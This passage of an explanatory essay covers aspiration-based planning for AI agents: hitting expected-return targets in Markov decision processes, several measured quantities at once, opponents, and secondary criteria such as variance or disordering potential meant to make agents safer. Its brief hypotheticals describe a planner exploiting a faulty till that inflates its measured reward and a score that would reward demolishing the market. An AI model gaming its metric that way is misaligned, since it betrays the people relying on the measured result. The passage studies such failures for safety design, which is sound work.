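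No action's target interval may be wider than the state's. Suppose the agent mixes staying at home with walking. The nearest interval of width 1 for walking is 3 to 4, with a midpoint of 3.5. The agent walks with probability 2.5/3.5 = 5/7, so the average lies between 5/7 · 3 ≈ 2.1 and 5/7 · 4 ≈ 2.9, within the household's range. If walking's target were its whole feasibility interval of 3 to 6, the midpoint would be 4.5 and the agent would walk with probability 5/9. It could then buy one pack every time or two packs every time, so its average could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.3. In general, if neither action's interval is wider than the state's, their mixture's interval isn't either, so a mixture with the right midpoint stays within the state's interval. The induction proof then works as before, with "equals the target" replaced by "lies in the target interval".

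The interval can become wider after a chance event without breaking the guarantee. If the agent takes the bus with a target of 2 to 3, rescaling both ends gives 3 to 4.5 at the market and exactly 0 after a late bus. The market interval is wider, but multiplying both its ends by ⅔ gives 2 to 3 again.

Dima and colleagues use a different rule for this step, because rescaling whole target regions doesn't work with several measured quantities at once. They rescale only the centre of the interval, place a copy of the old interval around it, and shrink the copy if it doesn't fit. This rule can turn a satisficer into an aspiring agent without any new instruction. Suppose only the bus is running, and the household wants at least three apples on average, so the target is 3 to 4. If the agent rescales both ends, it arrives at the market with a target of 4.5 to 6, which allows it to always buy two packs.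 If it rescales only the centre, the target is 4.75 to 5.75, which excludes always buying two packs. Designers who want to rule out maximizing will probably welcome this change, but it happens only when the next state's interval is wider than the action's.

### Three simpler methods

The coin toss that proved every value reachable can also be used as a planning method. To average 2.5 apples, the agent would follow the maximizing policy with probability 2.5/6 = 5/12 and stay at home otherwise. Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Playing Stochastic Games Precisely*, point out that this achieves an exact expected value in any MDP, and that for many kinds of objective the agent needs only one bit of memory, to record which policy it drew. Since the coin toss already guarantees the average, propagation differs from it in how the agent behaves along the way.

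SatisfIA's members reject the single lottery because it could lead a powerful agent to cause a disaster. Suppose an agent has to bring the global mean temperature back to its pre-industrial level. It could toss a weighted coin to choose between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, and the expected temperature would be on target. PIK's *The SatisfIA project* gives a more careful version of such a task, keeping warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. But if the range applies only to the expected temperature, the task still allows the same lottery. Propagation doesn't exclude it either, because step 2 allows any pair of actions on either side of the target. Propagation only makes moderate actions available, and a designer still needs a secondary criterion to make the agent choose them.

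Another simple method is to take, in each state, the action with the highest H(s, a) with a fixed probability q, and the action with the lowest L(s, a) otherwise. In the apple task the agent walks with probability q and then buys two packs with probability q, so its expected total is q · (3 + 3q). For 2.5 apples, q has to be about 0.54. The expected total is not linear in q, since q = ½ gives 2.25 apples and not three, and the relation becomes more complicated with more steps. But it is always continuous and runs from the lowest total to the highest, so some q gives the target. With a known model the designer can find this q by bisection, evaluating the policy once for each trial value. A more serious problem is that the agent takes an extreme action at every step, even if its totals over a long episode are moderate.

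The hard update, the most natural of the three methods, subtracts each reward from the agent's target. When nothing happens by chance, this gives exactly the same new target as rescaling. When chance plays a part, the remaining target may be one the agent can no longer reach. Suppose an agent has a target of ten, and its first action gives fifteen or one with equal probability. After fifteen, the remaining target is −5, but there is nothing more to collect or lose, so the agent ends with fifteen. After one, the remaining target is nine, which the agent collects, ending with ten. Its average return is 12.5. To average ten, it would have to end with a total of five whenever the first reward is one, if the task allows this.

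That correction shows the drawback of rescaling. The agent comes home with five instead of the ten the user asked for, which it could have had, only because it would have had fifteen in an episode that didn't happen. The excess and the shortfall cancel over many episodes, which suits a household that can store the surplus. For someone who needs ten on this trip, the hard update is better in this example, even though its average is biased.

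The methods compare as follows in the apple task with a target of 2.5.

| Method | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery between the extreme policies | 58% | 0% | 42% | 2.5 |
| Fixed mixing probability | 46% | 25% | 29% | 2.5 |
| Rescaling, staying paired with walking | 17% | 83% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Rescaling, taking the bus | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.5 |
| Hard update, taking the bus | 33% | 67% | 0% | 2 |

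With the hard update, the agent arrives at the market with a target of 2.5 but must buy at least three, so it buys one pack, and nothing makes up for the late buses. Among the methods with the right average, pairing staying with walking gives the lowest variance, and no policy in this task can average 2.5 with less.

### What the guarantee assumes

Dima and colleagues assume a finite model in which the agent never returns to a state it has left. Designers can often arrange this by making the time step part of the state, which requires one copy of each state per step. The restriction matters because the proof works backwards from the end of the episode. For example, an agent at a stall might be able to buy one apple, leave with nothing, or wait as often as it likes, with a target of one apple. Waiting keeps that target reachable, so clipping leaves it at one, and the agent may choose to wait.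 The same is true at every later step, so the agent could wait forever and never get an apple, even though its target is always reachable. The guarantee can extend to models with loops only if something ensures that the episode ends. Loops can also make the highest total infinite, and then a relative position in the interval has no meaning.

The need for a finite model is also a practical limitation, because the agent has to calculate L and H for every state it could reach. In larger tasks, it would have to learn approximations of them.

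For an auditor, the most important assumption is that the transition probabilities are correct. Suppose the bus actually arrives in time only half the time, but the model still uses ⅔. The agent takes the bus, aims for 3.75 apples when it reaches the market, and averages ½ · 3.75 = 1.875 instead of 2.5. The agent cannot notice the error within a trip, because each market visit goes to plan. With the right probability, the bus's interval would be 1.5 to 3, the market target would be 5, and the average would be ½ · 5 = 2.5.

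The general size of the error follows from the proof. At each step, the expected total moves away from the target by

Σₛ′ [P*(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] · [r(s, a, s′) + E(s′)]

where P* is the true probability and P the one in the model. For the bus this is (½ − ⅔) · 3.75 = −0.625. Over an episode these deviations add up, weighted by how often the agent meets each situation. If they all have the same sign, a long episode can end far from its target even though every single probability is nearly right.

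The user can correct such errors between episodes, but not when the agent has a single long task. Suppose a household eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, so each week it asks for 26 minus the number it still has. If the agent brings c apples too few on average, the reserve settles around 5 − c instead of shrinking by c every week, because each new request includes last week's shortfall.

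The basic method also requires the agent to compute both extreme policies, so an agent meant to avoid maximizing has to work out how to maximize and keep the result in memory. Under SatisfIA's definition this doesn't make it a maximizer, because it doesn't choose its actions by that calculation, but an auditor may still object to the agent storing a complete plan for maximizing. Computing that plan can also affect what the agent does. Suppose the market has a faulty till that can turn a trip into a receipt for 300 apples, and the metric is the number on the receipt. The agent arrives by bus with a target of 3.75, as before. It may now pick the till as its overshooting action and use it with probability 0.75/297, or about one time in 400. The agent would need a larger exploit less often to reach its average, but the guarantee doesn't rule out using it.

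Designers can avoid computing the extremes by using milder reference policies. Dima and colleagues prove that the scheme stays correct if the expected totals of a few fixed policies replace the true limits, as long as the target lies among those totals. With one metric, two policies are enough. In the apple task, the designer could choose "stay at home" and "walk and buy one pack", and have both policies buy one pack if the agent is ever at the market. The starting interval is then 0 to 3, which contains 2.5, and the agent never considers two packs or the till. However, the range of targets is smaller, so this agent couldn't accept a request for four apples.

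### Hitting a target against an opponent

In all these examples, the random events have known probabilities. Chen and colleagues study what happens when an opponent makes some of the moves. One player, the Preciser, wants the expected total to equal a given value, and the other, the Spoiler, wants it to be anything else. One of their examples is a gambling machine for which the law sets a minimum expected payback. The operator wants the expected payback to equal this minimum however the customers play, because paying less is illegal and paying more reduces profit.

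A single lottery at the start no longer works when an opponent also makes choices. Suppose an agent wants exactly five apples on average, and a merchant decides which of two stalls to open. One stall sells three or six apples, the other two or eight. If the agent plans for the first stall, it decides in advance to buy the larger amount with probability ⅔, which gives an average of five. If the merchant then opens the second stall, the same plan gives ⅓ · 2 + ⅔ · 8 = 6. The agent has to wait for the merchant's move before choosing its probabilities, and at the second stall it should buy eight apples half the time. Chen and colleagues' winning strategy likewise randomizes again after each of the opponent's moves. After a chance event, the agent may offset a low target in one state with a high target in another. After an opponent's move, it has to keep the same average whatever the move was,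 because the opponent's moves have no given probabilities to average over.

Against an opponent, some values become impossible to guarantee. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the Preciser or the Spoiler gets the last move, and that player chooses whether the Preciser wins or loses. The Preciser wants to win with probability exactly ½. If he commits to a strategy first, the Spoiler's choice can shift that probability by ½, so she can make him miss the target. If she commits first, he can do the opposite of what she does and win with probability exactly ½. So neither player has a strategy that works against every strategy of the other.

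Chen and colleagues give the condition under which the Preciser can succeed. Let m be the smallest number he can keep the expected total from exceeding, whatever the Spoiler does, and M the largest number he can keep it from falling below. If the game is certain to end, and m is at most M after every possible history, he can guarantee every value from m to M and no others. Without an opponent, m and M are L and H. In the coin example, m is 1 and M is 0 once the Spoiler has the last move, so the Preciser can't guarantee any exact value.

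The amount of memory the player aiming for the target needs depends on whether his memory can change at random. With random changes, he needs at most twice as many memory states as there are game states when the objective is total reward. Without random changes, he may need exponentially many, because he has to remember the Spoiler's moves to compensate for them at the end.

Games that may never end cause the same problem as the stall where the agent can wait forever. Chen and colleagues construct a small game with a loop in which the Preciser can either keep the probability of reaching a goal at or below 0.5 or make it 1, but cannot guarantee any exact value from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1. If he randomizes again after his first move, the Spoiler can then change the probability. If he doesn't, she keeps him in the loop forever and he never reaches the goal. He can still get as close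 as he likes to the value he wants, but in a slightly changed version of the game he can't do that either.

A designer who doesn't trust the figure of ⅔ for the bus can plan as if an opponent decides whether it is late. Once the agent is on board, a late bus means no apples and a punctual one means at least three, so the agent cannot guarantee any exact average. If it instead walks and buys one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stays at home, it averages 2.5 apples regardless of the bus.

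## Planning for several measured quantities at once

A household may want oranges as well as apples, and it has a limit on what it can spend. Dima and colleagues represent the totals of an episode as a point with d coordinates, one for each evaluation metric. The aspiration is then a region of acceptable points. For ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each, the region contains every point (oranges, apples, cost) in which the numbers of oranges and apples are at least zero and add up to ten, and the cost is at most ten euros.

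The region has to be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. As with one metric, only the averages have to lie in the region. "Ten apples or ten oranges, but no mixture" is not convex, and it would make a poor target for averages, because an agent that brings home ten apples on half its trips and ten oranges on the other half averages five of each, which is outside the region.

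### What the agent can reach

Suppose an agent passes a stall and then a kiosk, and the metrics are the numbers of apples and oranges it buys. At the stall it can buy four apples, four oranges or nothing. The kiosk is open half the time and offers the same three choices. An agent that buys apples whenever it can averages 4 + ½ · 4 = 6 apples and no oranges, which is the point (6, 0). An agent that always buys oranges instead averages (0, 6), and one that buys nothing averages (0, 0).

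With one metric, the feasible totals formed an interval. With several, they form a set F that the agent can calculate backwards in the same way:

F(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + F(s′)]

F(s) = the convex hull of all the sets F(s, a)

Here r lists the changes in the d metrics. Multiplying a set by a number scales all its points, and adding two sets means adding every point of one to every point of the other. The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the actions' sets, and it is used because the agent can randomize among actions. In the example, F is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) at an open kiosk, and the point (0, 0) at a closed one. After buying four apples at the stall, the agent can reach any point in the triangle with corners (4, 0), (6, 0) and (4, 2). The hull of the three actions' triangles has corners (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6).

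The result is always a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. For each corner, there is a deterministic policy without memory that reaches it. This is because each corner sticks out further than any other point in some direction, such as "apples minus oranges". Maximizing that quantity as an ordinary reward reaches the corner, and the Bellman equation gives a deterministic policy that does this.

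The number of corners can grow quickly. If an action leads to one of two states whose feasible sets are polygons with m and n corners, the averaged polygon can have m + n corners. With more metrics, the number can grow even faster.

Outside the standard model, the reachable set can be even harder to work with. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025), which studies agents that may not see the full state, gives an example in which the set has infinitely many extreme points and some averages need an arbitrarily large memory. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers one return under several models, as a designer might when unsure whether the bus is on time ½ or ⅔ of the time. If the models differ only in their rewards, the reachable combinations form a polytope, and memoryless policies can reach all of it. If the transition probabilities also differ, the combinations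 that memoryless policies reach may not form a convex set.

### Reference policies

Dima and colleagues replace the exact set with a simplex, the simplest shape with d dimensions. It is an interval for one metric, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. The designer chooses d + 1 reference policies and calculates each policy's expected totals from every state and after every action. In each case, the d + 1 results are the corners of the simplex. The agent aims only for points inside the simplex, all of which it can reach by mixing the policies.

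In the example, the policies "buy nothing", "apples at every chance" and "oranges at every chance" span the entire feasible set. A simplex usually covers only part of the feasible set. If an agent could independently buy up to four apples and up to four oranges, the feasible set would be a square, and no triangle inside a square covers more than half of it. The designer must therefore choose reference policies that suit the target.

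The simplex also gives a rule for passing a target on to the next state. Any target in an action's simplex is a weighted average of the corners, and the weights are unique as long as the simplex isn't flat. When the agent sees the next state, it applies the same weights to the corners there to get the new target. With one metric, this is the earlier rescaling, with weights 1 − λ and λ. As in that case, the rule preserves the target on average because each reference policy's total after an action equals the expected change plus its expected total from the next state, and any fixed weighted average of the policies' totals has the same property.

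For example, suppose the agent has bought four apples and its target for that action is (4, 1), which is halfway between (4, 0), the corner for "buy nothing", and (4, 2), the corner for "oranges at every chance". At an open kiosk, the new target is halfway between (0, 0) and (0, 4), which is (0, 2). At a closed kiosk, it is (0, 0). The average total is (4, 0) + ½ · (0, 2) = (4, 1).

### One decision by hand

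The household asks for two apples and two oranges on average, so the target is (2, 2). None of the three actions at the stall has a triangle that contains this point, so the agent has to mix them.

1. It draws a line from the target to each corner of the state's triangle and lists the actions whose triangles the line meets. Dima and colleagues call this list a directional action set. It is never empty, because it contains the action that the corner's own reference policy would take.
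2. It picks one candidate action from each list and one free candidate from all actions. The designer can use any rule for these choices.
3. For each directional candidate, it moves the target along the line until the target enters that action's triangle. For the free candidate, it moves the target towards the middle of the action's triangle.
4. It finds probabilities for the d + 2 candidates that make their targets average to the original target. If several solutions exist, it takes the one that gives the free candidate the highest probability.
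5. It draws a candidate at random, takes the action, and maps the action's target to the next state.

Step 4 is a linear program (it optimizes a linear quantity under linear conditions), which standard software solves quickly. In the example, each line meets only one action's triangle.

| Corner | Action | Target for the action | Target at an open kiosk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Buy nothing | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
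| (6, 0) | Four apples | (4, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 6) | Four oranges | (1, 4) | (2, 0) |

The three action targets average to (2, 2) if each has probability ⅓. Whichever action is the free candidate, it has the same target as the directional candidate for that action, so the free candidate gets the full ⅓ and the directional one gets zero. At an open kiosk, the agent picks with equal probability between the two choices that average to its new target. Over many trips, it brings home no fruit one time in six, four pieces four times in six, and eight pieces one time in six. Drawing one of the three reference policies at the start would have given the same average, but each of these totals would have occurred a third of the time.

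The linear program has more to determine if the stall also sells a bag with one apple and one orange. The bag's triangle has corners (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the target lies on an edge of that triangle. If the bag is the free candidate, the agent takes it with certainty. But if the free candidate is the four apples and the agent picks the bag as its candidate for the corner (0, 0), the four apples get probability zero. The targets for the four apples and the four oranges each add up to five pieces of fruit, while the bag's adds up to four, so no mixture that includes a crate can average the required four. A designer who wants the free choice to matter must therefore also choose the directional candidates carefully.

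Dima and colleagues prove that the linear program always has a solution. Each directional candidate pushes the target towards a corner of the simplex. Since the target lies inside the simplex, suitable weights make the pushes cancel out.

### When the target is a region

An agent that maps every point of a target region to the next state can end up outside the region. Suppose a coin toss takes it to an apple stall or an orange stall, where it can buy up to four pieces, and the household wants two pieces on average in any mixture. The target is the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Mapping the whole line would allow zero to four apples at one stall and zero to four oranges at the other. An agent that bought four pieces at either stall would meet the target there, but it would average four pieces instead of two.

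The agent therefore uses the rule already described for intervals, which maps only the centre of the region and shrinks a copy of the region to fit around the mapped centre. Here the centre, (1, 1), becomes two apples at the apple stall and two oranges at the orange stall. A copy of the line does not fit at either stall, so it shrinks to a point, and the agent averages two pieces of fruit, as it should.

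It shifts and shrinks the region in step 3 too. Suppose the household at the first stall accepts any average from 1.5 to 2.5 for each fruit, so the target is a square with sides of 1 around (2, 2). For buying nothing, the full square fits, centred on (½, ½). For the four apples, the largest copy that fits along the line has sides of 0.8 and is centred on (4.4, 0.8). If the four apples are the free candidate, the agent can take them with a probability of up to 38 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the exact target.

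If the agent shrinks all the squares to points at this step, it can take the four apples half the time, but it then has to hit an exact target at the kiosk. Dima and colleagues let the designer set a schedule for this trade-off. One schedule they suggest shrinks the volume of the region by equal amounts at each step, so that the target becomes a single point at the end of the episode. Designers could also clip the region by keeping only the part of the shifted copy that lies inside the simplex. Clipping leaves larger regions, but it can add d + 1 faces at each step, and the number of corners may become very large.

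### What is proved and what is conjectured

Under the same assumptions as in the one-metric case, the algorithm brings the expected totals into the target region whenever that region overlaps the starting state's simplex. The proof uses the same backward induction.

The time needed for each decision also has a proven bound. If the target region is a simplex, choosing an action takes time of order d⁴ · |A| · L, where d is the number of metrics, |A| is the number of actions and L measures the numerical precision of the linear programs. Mapping the target to the next state takes time of order d³ · L. The bound for choosing an action therefore grows sixteenfold when the number of metrics doubles, but it doesn't depend on the number of states. Before the episode, each reference policy requires a backward pass over all possible transitions.

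Nobody has proved how many passes the agent needs to find suitable reference policies, but Dima and colleagues measured the number in simulations. Their search starts from a feasible point in the target region and a random direction, and calculates a policy whose totals lie roughly in that direction from the point. If the totals of the policies found so far don't surround the point, it looks for another policy on the opposite side. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from one to eight, using random decision trees with ten steps, two actions per state and two possible outcomes per action. The search took fewer than 2d + 1 passes on average, which would be the expected number if the totals fell in uniformly random directions around the point. With one metric, that would be three passes, the average number of coin tosses needed to see both sides.

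Dima and colleagues conjecture from this that the number of passes grows in proportion to d in other well-behaved random environments. I think the tests are too easy to support much more than a conjecture. The target was five for every metric, which is about what ten steps add up to when each change is a random number between 0 and 1. That puts the target in the middle of the feasible set, with policies on all sides. The search may take much longer for a target near the edge, where most policies lie on one side.

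This search measures angles, so the choice of units also affects it. If the designer switches from euros to cents, the search may find different reference policies. The rest of the algorithm does not depend on the units.

### Probabilities as targets

An event's probability is the average of a metric that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A designer can therefore require each good event to have probability at least α and each bad event to have probability at most β. With k good events and d − k bad ones, the target region is the box [α, 1]ᵏ × [0, β]ᵈ⁻ᵏ. The events may overlap or depend on each other.

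This covers the percentile requirements from the raffle task, if the state includes the number of apples so far. The requirements of eight apples on ¾ of trips and fourteen on half of them become the box [¾, 1] × [½, 1]. The policy "protect a win" reaches its corner (¾, ½).

*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) treats each possible outcome as a separate event, so each point in the feasible set specifies the full distribution of outcomes. If a distribution is in that set, some strategy produces it exactly.

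If a metric adds 1 whenever the agent enters a shop, its average is the expected number of shop visits, which can exceed the probability of visiting any shop. To measure that probability, the state has to record whether the agent has already been in a shop. According to *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026), policies for such goals need memory in general, but not if the agent can never leave a target state after reaching it. Dima and colleagues avoid the problem by defining events on the final states of the episode.

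Boxes also take more computation. A box for ten events has 1,024 corners, compared with 11 for a simplex, and the general bound for choosing an action grows with the number of corners. The polynomial bound in d therefore doesn't hold for boxes. The designer could place a simplex inside the box but would lose some acceptable outcomes. As with an interval, a designer who wants to rule out maximizing also has to set the upper limit for good events below the highest reachable probability.

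### Solving for the whole policy

With a known model, the agent could skip propagation and calculate a complete policy in one go. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. For every state except the starting one,

Σₐ x(s, a) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ x(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

because the agent has to leave a state as often as it arrives there. The expected totals are weighted sums of the x(s, a). If the target region has flat faces, a single linear program finds suitable values, and the agent then takes each action in proportion to its x(s, a). *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) develops a faster method for general convex conditions on these frequencies, such as staying close to the frequencies of a trusted policy. Compared with propagation, this approach needs a variable for every state and action, and it yields one finished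 policy. Propagation leaves later choices open, and a designer can use them for other purposes.

The same frequencies can be used to work out how much randomness a target requires. Any point in a d-dimensional polytope is a weighted average of at most d + 1 corners, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. A one-off lottery over at most d + 1 deterministic policies can therefore hit any feasible target. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) calls these lotteries mixing policies.

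Constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximizes one quantity while keeping others within limits, have a similar rule. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves that with N constraints, a mixture of N + 1 stationary policies is optimal. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) sharpens the rule for long-run averages by counting only the constraints that bind at the optimum. If these span r dimensions, r + 1 deterministic policies are enough. The agent can also randomize its actions along the way. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) shows that, for a finite number of steps, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and randomizes over no more actions than there are constraints.

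### Learning to reach a region

An agent without a model can learn policies that reach a convex region. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) turns the problem into a series of ordinary reward-maximizing tasks. In each round, the algorithm combines the metrics into one weighted reward, trains a policy on it, measures that policy's average totals, and adjusts the weights. If the policies so far have bought too many apples, for example, the next reward penalizes buying apples. After T rounds, the agent picks one of the T policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

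In the basic version of the theorem, where the region is a cone, the distance between the expected totals and a reachable region is at most

(B / (1 − γ) + ε₁) / √T + ε₀ + 2ε₁

where B limits the size of the measurements in one step, ε₀ is the error in training each policy and ε₁ the error in measuring it. For bounded convex regions the guarantee is similar but slightly weaker. The first term shrinks with more rounds, but ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many. The other two terms never go away. With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, even perfect training and measurement would need a million rounds to guarantee a distance of 0.1.

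The method did much better in experiments than this bound suggests. Miryoosefi and colleagues tested it on a small grid where a simulated Mars rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. They required a discounted probability of hitting a rock of at most 0.2 and an average reward of at least −0.17. Over 25 runs, the method met the safety limit and came close to the reward of a competing method after about 8,000 steps, similar to the number the competing method needed. It could also make the rover spread its visits more evenly over the grid, a requirement the competing method can't express.

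When the aim is only to reach the region, a policy doesn't have to maximize its expected reward. About zero or more is enough, so the learner can stop training early. The agent still follows one policy for a whole episode, and only the random choice between policies puts the average in the region.

Dima and colleagues argue that their method could need far fewer learning passes, about d instead of 1/ε² for an error of ε. This comparison assumes that the conjecture about random trees is true. It also leaves out the errors that arise when the agent has to learn the corners of its simplices from experience, which would make the average inaccurate, just as wrong transition probabilities do.

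Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, want the average of the rewards the agent actually receives over a long run to end up in the region, whatever an opponent does. This is a stronger goal than a correct expectation. Their method builds on a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell. The agent keeps track of its average so far. Whenever it comes back to a certain reference state and the average is outside the region, it finds the nearest point in the region and follows the policy that pushes the average hardest in that direction until it is next in that state.

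Suppose our fruit buyer makes a trip every day and should average two apples and two oranges per trip, but has so far averaged three apples and one and a half oranges. The direction towards the target is (−1, ½), so the agent acts as if each apple lost it one point and each orange earned it half a point. On the next trip it takes an orange whenever it can. If the kiosk is open less often than the agent believed, the running average shows the shortfall and the agent makes up for it on later trips, a correction that propagation lacks.

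To learn these policies, the agent needs a finite list of directions. For k metrics, rewards of size up to M and a permitted distance of ε from the region, C · (2M/ε)ᵏ directions are enough, where C depends only on k. With two metrics, halving the permitted distance can therefore require four times as many policies. In a simulated greenhouse with a target region for temperature and humidity, however, nine directions were enough. The average stayed mostly on the region's edge in three runs of 100,000 steps, although an opponent tried to push it out.

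A room that is alternately too hot and too cold can still have the right average temperature. Mannor and Shimkin suggest adding a metric that is 1 whenever the temperature is outside an acceptable range and 0 otherwise, and requiring its long-run average to approach zero.

Steering is less suitable for an agent that should avoid extremes, because each policy it uses maximizes something. It also requires an agent that keeps returning to the same state, and its guarantee holds only in the long run, not for a single trip. Mannor and Shimkin add that without an opponent, the agent doesn't need to steer, since a fixed randomized policy can reach any average that steering can.

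## Using the remaining freedom to choose safer actions

The planners for one and for several metrics meet the target whichever suitable candidate actions the agent picks, so a designer can add a rule for choosing among them, called a secondary criterion, without changing the average. Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, tries several simple criteria for an agent with one metric, and Dima and colleagues propose others for any number of metrics. Some of these criteria make the total more predictable, and others should keep the agent away from harm that no metric measures.

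### How much freedom a target leaves

In Heitzig's example, an agent has seven days to end up with fourteen more apples than it started with. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six. A maximizer has only one plan, which is to harvest six apples every day. An agent that needs to gain exactly fourteen can choose among 965,644 plans, and if the household accepts a gain of thirteen to fifteen, it can choose among about 2.9 million.

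An agent that randomizes has even more freedom. In the market task with walking, the bus and staying at home, a policy without memory is defined by three probabilities: those of walking, taking the bus, and buying two packs at the market. Only one combination averages the maximum of six apples. The combinations that average exactly 2.5 form a surface in this three-dimensional space, so the agent can vary two of the probabilities and adjust the third to keep the average. But a surface has no volume, so a policy drawn at random would almost never land on it, whereas policies that average between two and three apples fill about 35 per cent of the space. An exact target usually removes one dimension from the set of suitable policies, while an interval removes none. Heitzig prefers intervals partly because a policy that hits a number exactly has to be very special, and special policies may be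 dangerous.

The freedom to choose safer actions shrinks as the target return approaches either end of the feasible range, and a secondary criterion makes no difference for a household that asks for the maximum.

### Scores that look one step ahead

The simplest criteria use only numbers that the planner has already computed. The squared deviation of the aspiration measures how far an action moves the target:

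SDA(s, a) = [E(s, a) − E(s)]² / [H(s) − L(s)]²

The score is 0 if the action leaves the target unchanged. A low score should reduce the variance of the total, because the agent then randomizes less between high and low targets, but the score leaves out everything that happens after the choice. In the market task with a target of 2.5, taking the bus scores 0, walking about 0.007 and staying at home about 0.17. An agent that minimizes the score takes the bus, and its totals have a variance of 4.25. If it mixed staying at home with walking, the variance would be only 1.25.

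Two further scores should steer the agent away from extreme actions. The squared extremity of the aspiration is

SEA(s, a) = 4 · [λ(s, a) − ½]²

where λ(s, a) is the relative position of the action's target in its feasibility interval, as before. The score is 0 in the middle of the interval and 1 at either end. The squared extremity of the step change, SED(s, a), has the same form, but replaces λ with the relative position of the action's expected reward between the lowest and highest expected rewards available in that state.

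In the fourteen-apple task, harvesting a apples on the first day gives SEA = [(14 − a)/36]² and SED = (a/6)². An agent that minimizes SEA harvests six apples on the first day, six on the second and two on the third, and then rests. An agent that minimizes SED does nothing for four days. On the fifth day it has to harvest two apples, because it can collect at most twelve on the last two days, and then it harvests six on each of those.

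Heitzig also adds the two scores and gets harvests of 6, 4, 2 and 1 apples, after which the agent randomizes between zero and one apple until it has the last one. These numbers come from adding the raw squares, (14 − a)² + a². The scores as he defines them give the second square 36 times the weight of the first on day one. With those scores, the agent harvests 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 apples and then a total of nine over the last two days, so the change of scale moves most of the harvest from the first days to the last.

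| Rule | Apples harvested, day 1 to day 7 | Sum of squared daily harvests |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize SEA | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 76 |
| Minimize SED | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 76 |
| Minimize the sum, raw squares | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more | 58 |
| Minimize the sum, scores as defined | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order | 48 |
| Spread evenly | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 28 |

None of the rules based on these scores finds the even schedule. SEA treats today's harvest as free and SED treats all later harvests as free. A score that avoids extreme days has to include the cost of the days that follow. Let W(E, n) be the smallest possible sum of squared harvests for an agent that needs E apples in n days. Then

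W(E, n) = minₐ [a² + W(E − a, n − 1)]

and the best first step is to harvest E/n apples, if that is a whole number. The agent harvests two apples a day. The formula has the same structure as the Bellman equation.

### Scores that look further ahead

The variance of the total has a formula of this kind. Dima and colleagues calculate the expected square of the total, M, and subtract the square of the expected total:

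M(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r² + 2r · V(s′) + M(s′)]

Var(s, a) = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)²

Here r means r(s, a, s′), and V(s′) and M(s′) are for the policy that the agent will follow from s′. For the bus, M at the market is ¼ · 36 + ¾ · 9 = 15.75, so M(s, a) is ⅔ · 15.75 = 10.5 and the variance is 10.5 − 2.5² = 4.25.

To use this formula, the agent must know what it will do later, which depends on the target it will then have. The basic planner only draws one action at a time, so Dima and colleagues extend it to calculate the probabilities of all actions. The agent must do this for every state and target it might encounter. In a long task with many chance events, this could remove most of propagation's speed advantage.

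The disordering potential avoids this problem because it depends only on the state. It measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent malfunctioned or tried to make it so. The measure of unpredictability is Shannon entropy, which equals the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes when all are equally likely. The formulas are

D(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [D(s′) − log P(s′ | s, a)]

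D(s) = log Σₐ exp D(s, a)

with D = 0 at the end of the episode. The second line follows from choosing the action probabilities pₐ that make Σₐ pₐ · [D(s, a) − log pₐ] as large as possible. These are proportional to exp D(s, a).

At the market, the agent can buy one pack or two, so D = log 2. Walking there adds no uncertainty, so it also has D = log 2. Taking the bus allows three outcomes (one pack, two packs or a late bus), and the most disorderly policy makes them equally likely, so D = log 3. Staying at home has D = 0. At home the sum is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, one for each course the trip can take, so D = log 6. Under this criterion, the agent prefers walking to taking the bus.

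Dima and colleagues define the disordering potential as the entropy of the sequence of states, but their formula also counts the agent's choice of action. A machine with two buttons that do the same thing therefore scores higher than the same machine with one. The score also doesn't depend on what the outcomes mean. A room with ten light switches offers 1,024 combinations, so it scores higher than a room with one button that burns the house down. An agent that only minimized this score would have a reason to demolish the market, because destroying options can lower its disordering potential.

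Heitzig proposes the expected distance of the end state from the start, which would count the demolition against the agent:

T(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · T(s′)

If the episode ends in s′, T(s′) is the distance d(s′, s₀) from the starting state s₀. Otherwise it is the average of T(s′, a′) over the actions a′ the agent will take there, so computing this score requires the whole policy, as computing the variance does. The designer has to choose d so that the wanted change, fourteen apples in the kitchen, adds little to the score and unwanted changes add a lot. Damage that the agent causes and repairs before the end adds nothing.

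If designers have records of how people do the task, they can penalize departures from a default policy π⁰ learned from them. Dima and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

K(s, a) = log [p̂ / π⁰(a | s)] + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · K(s′)

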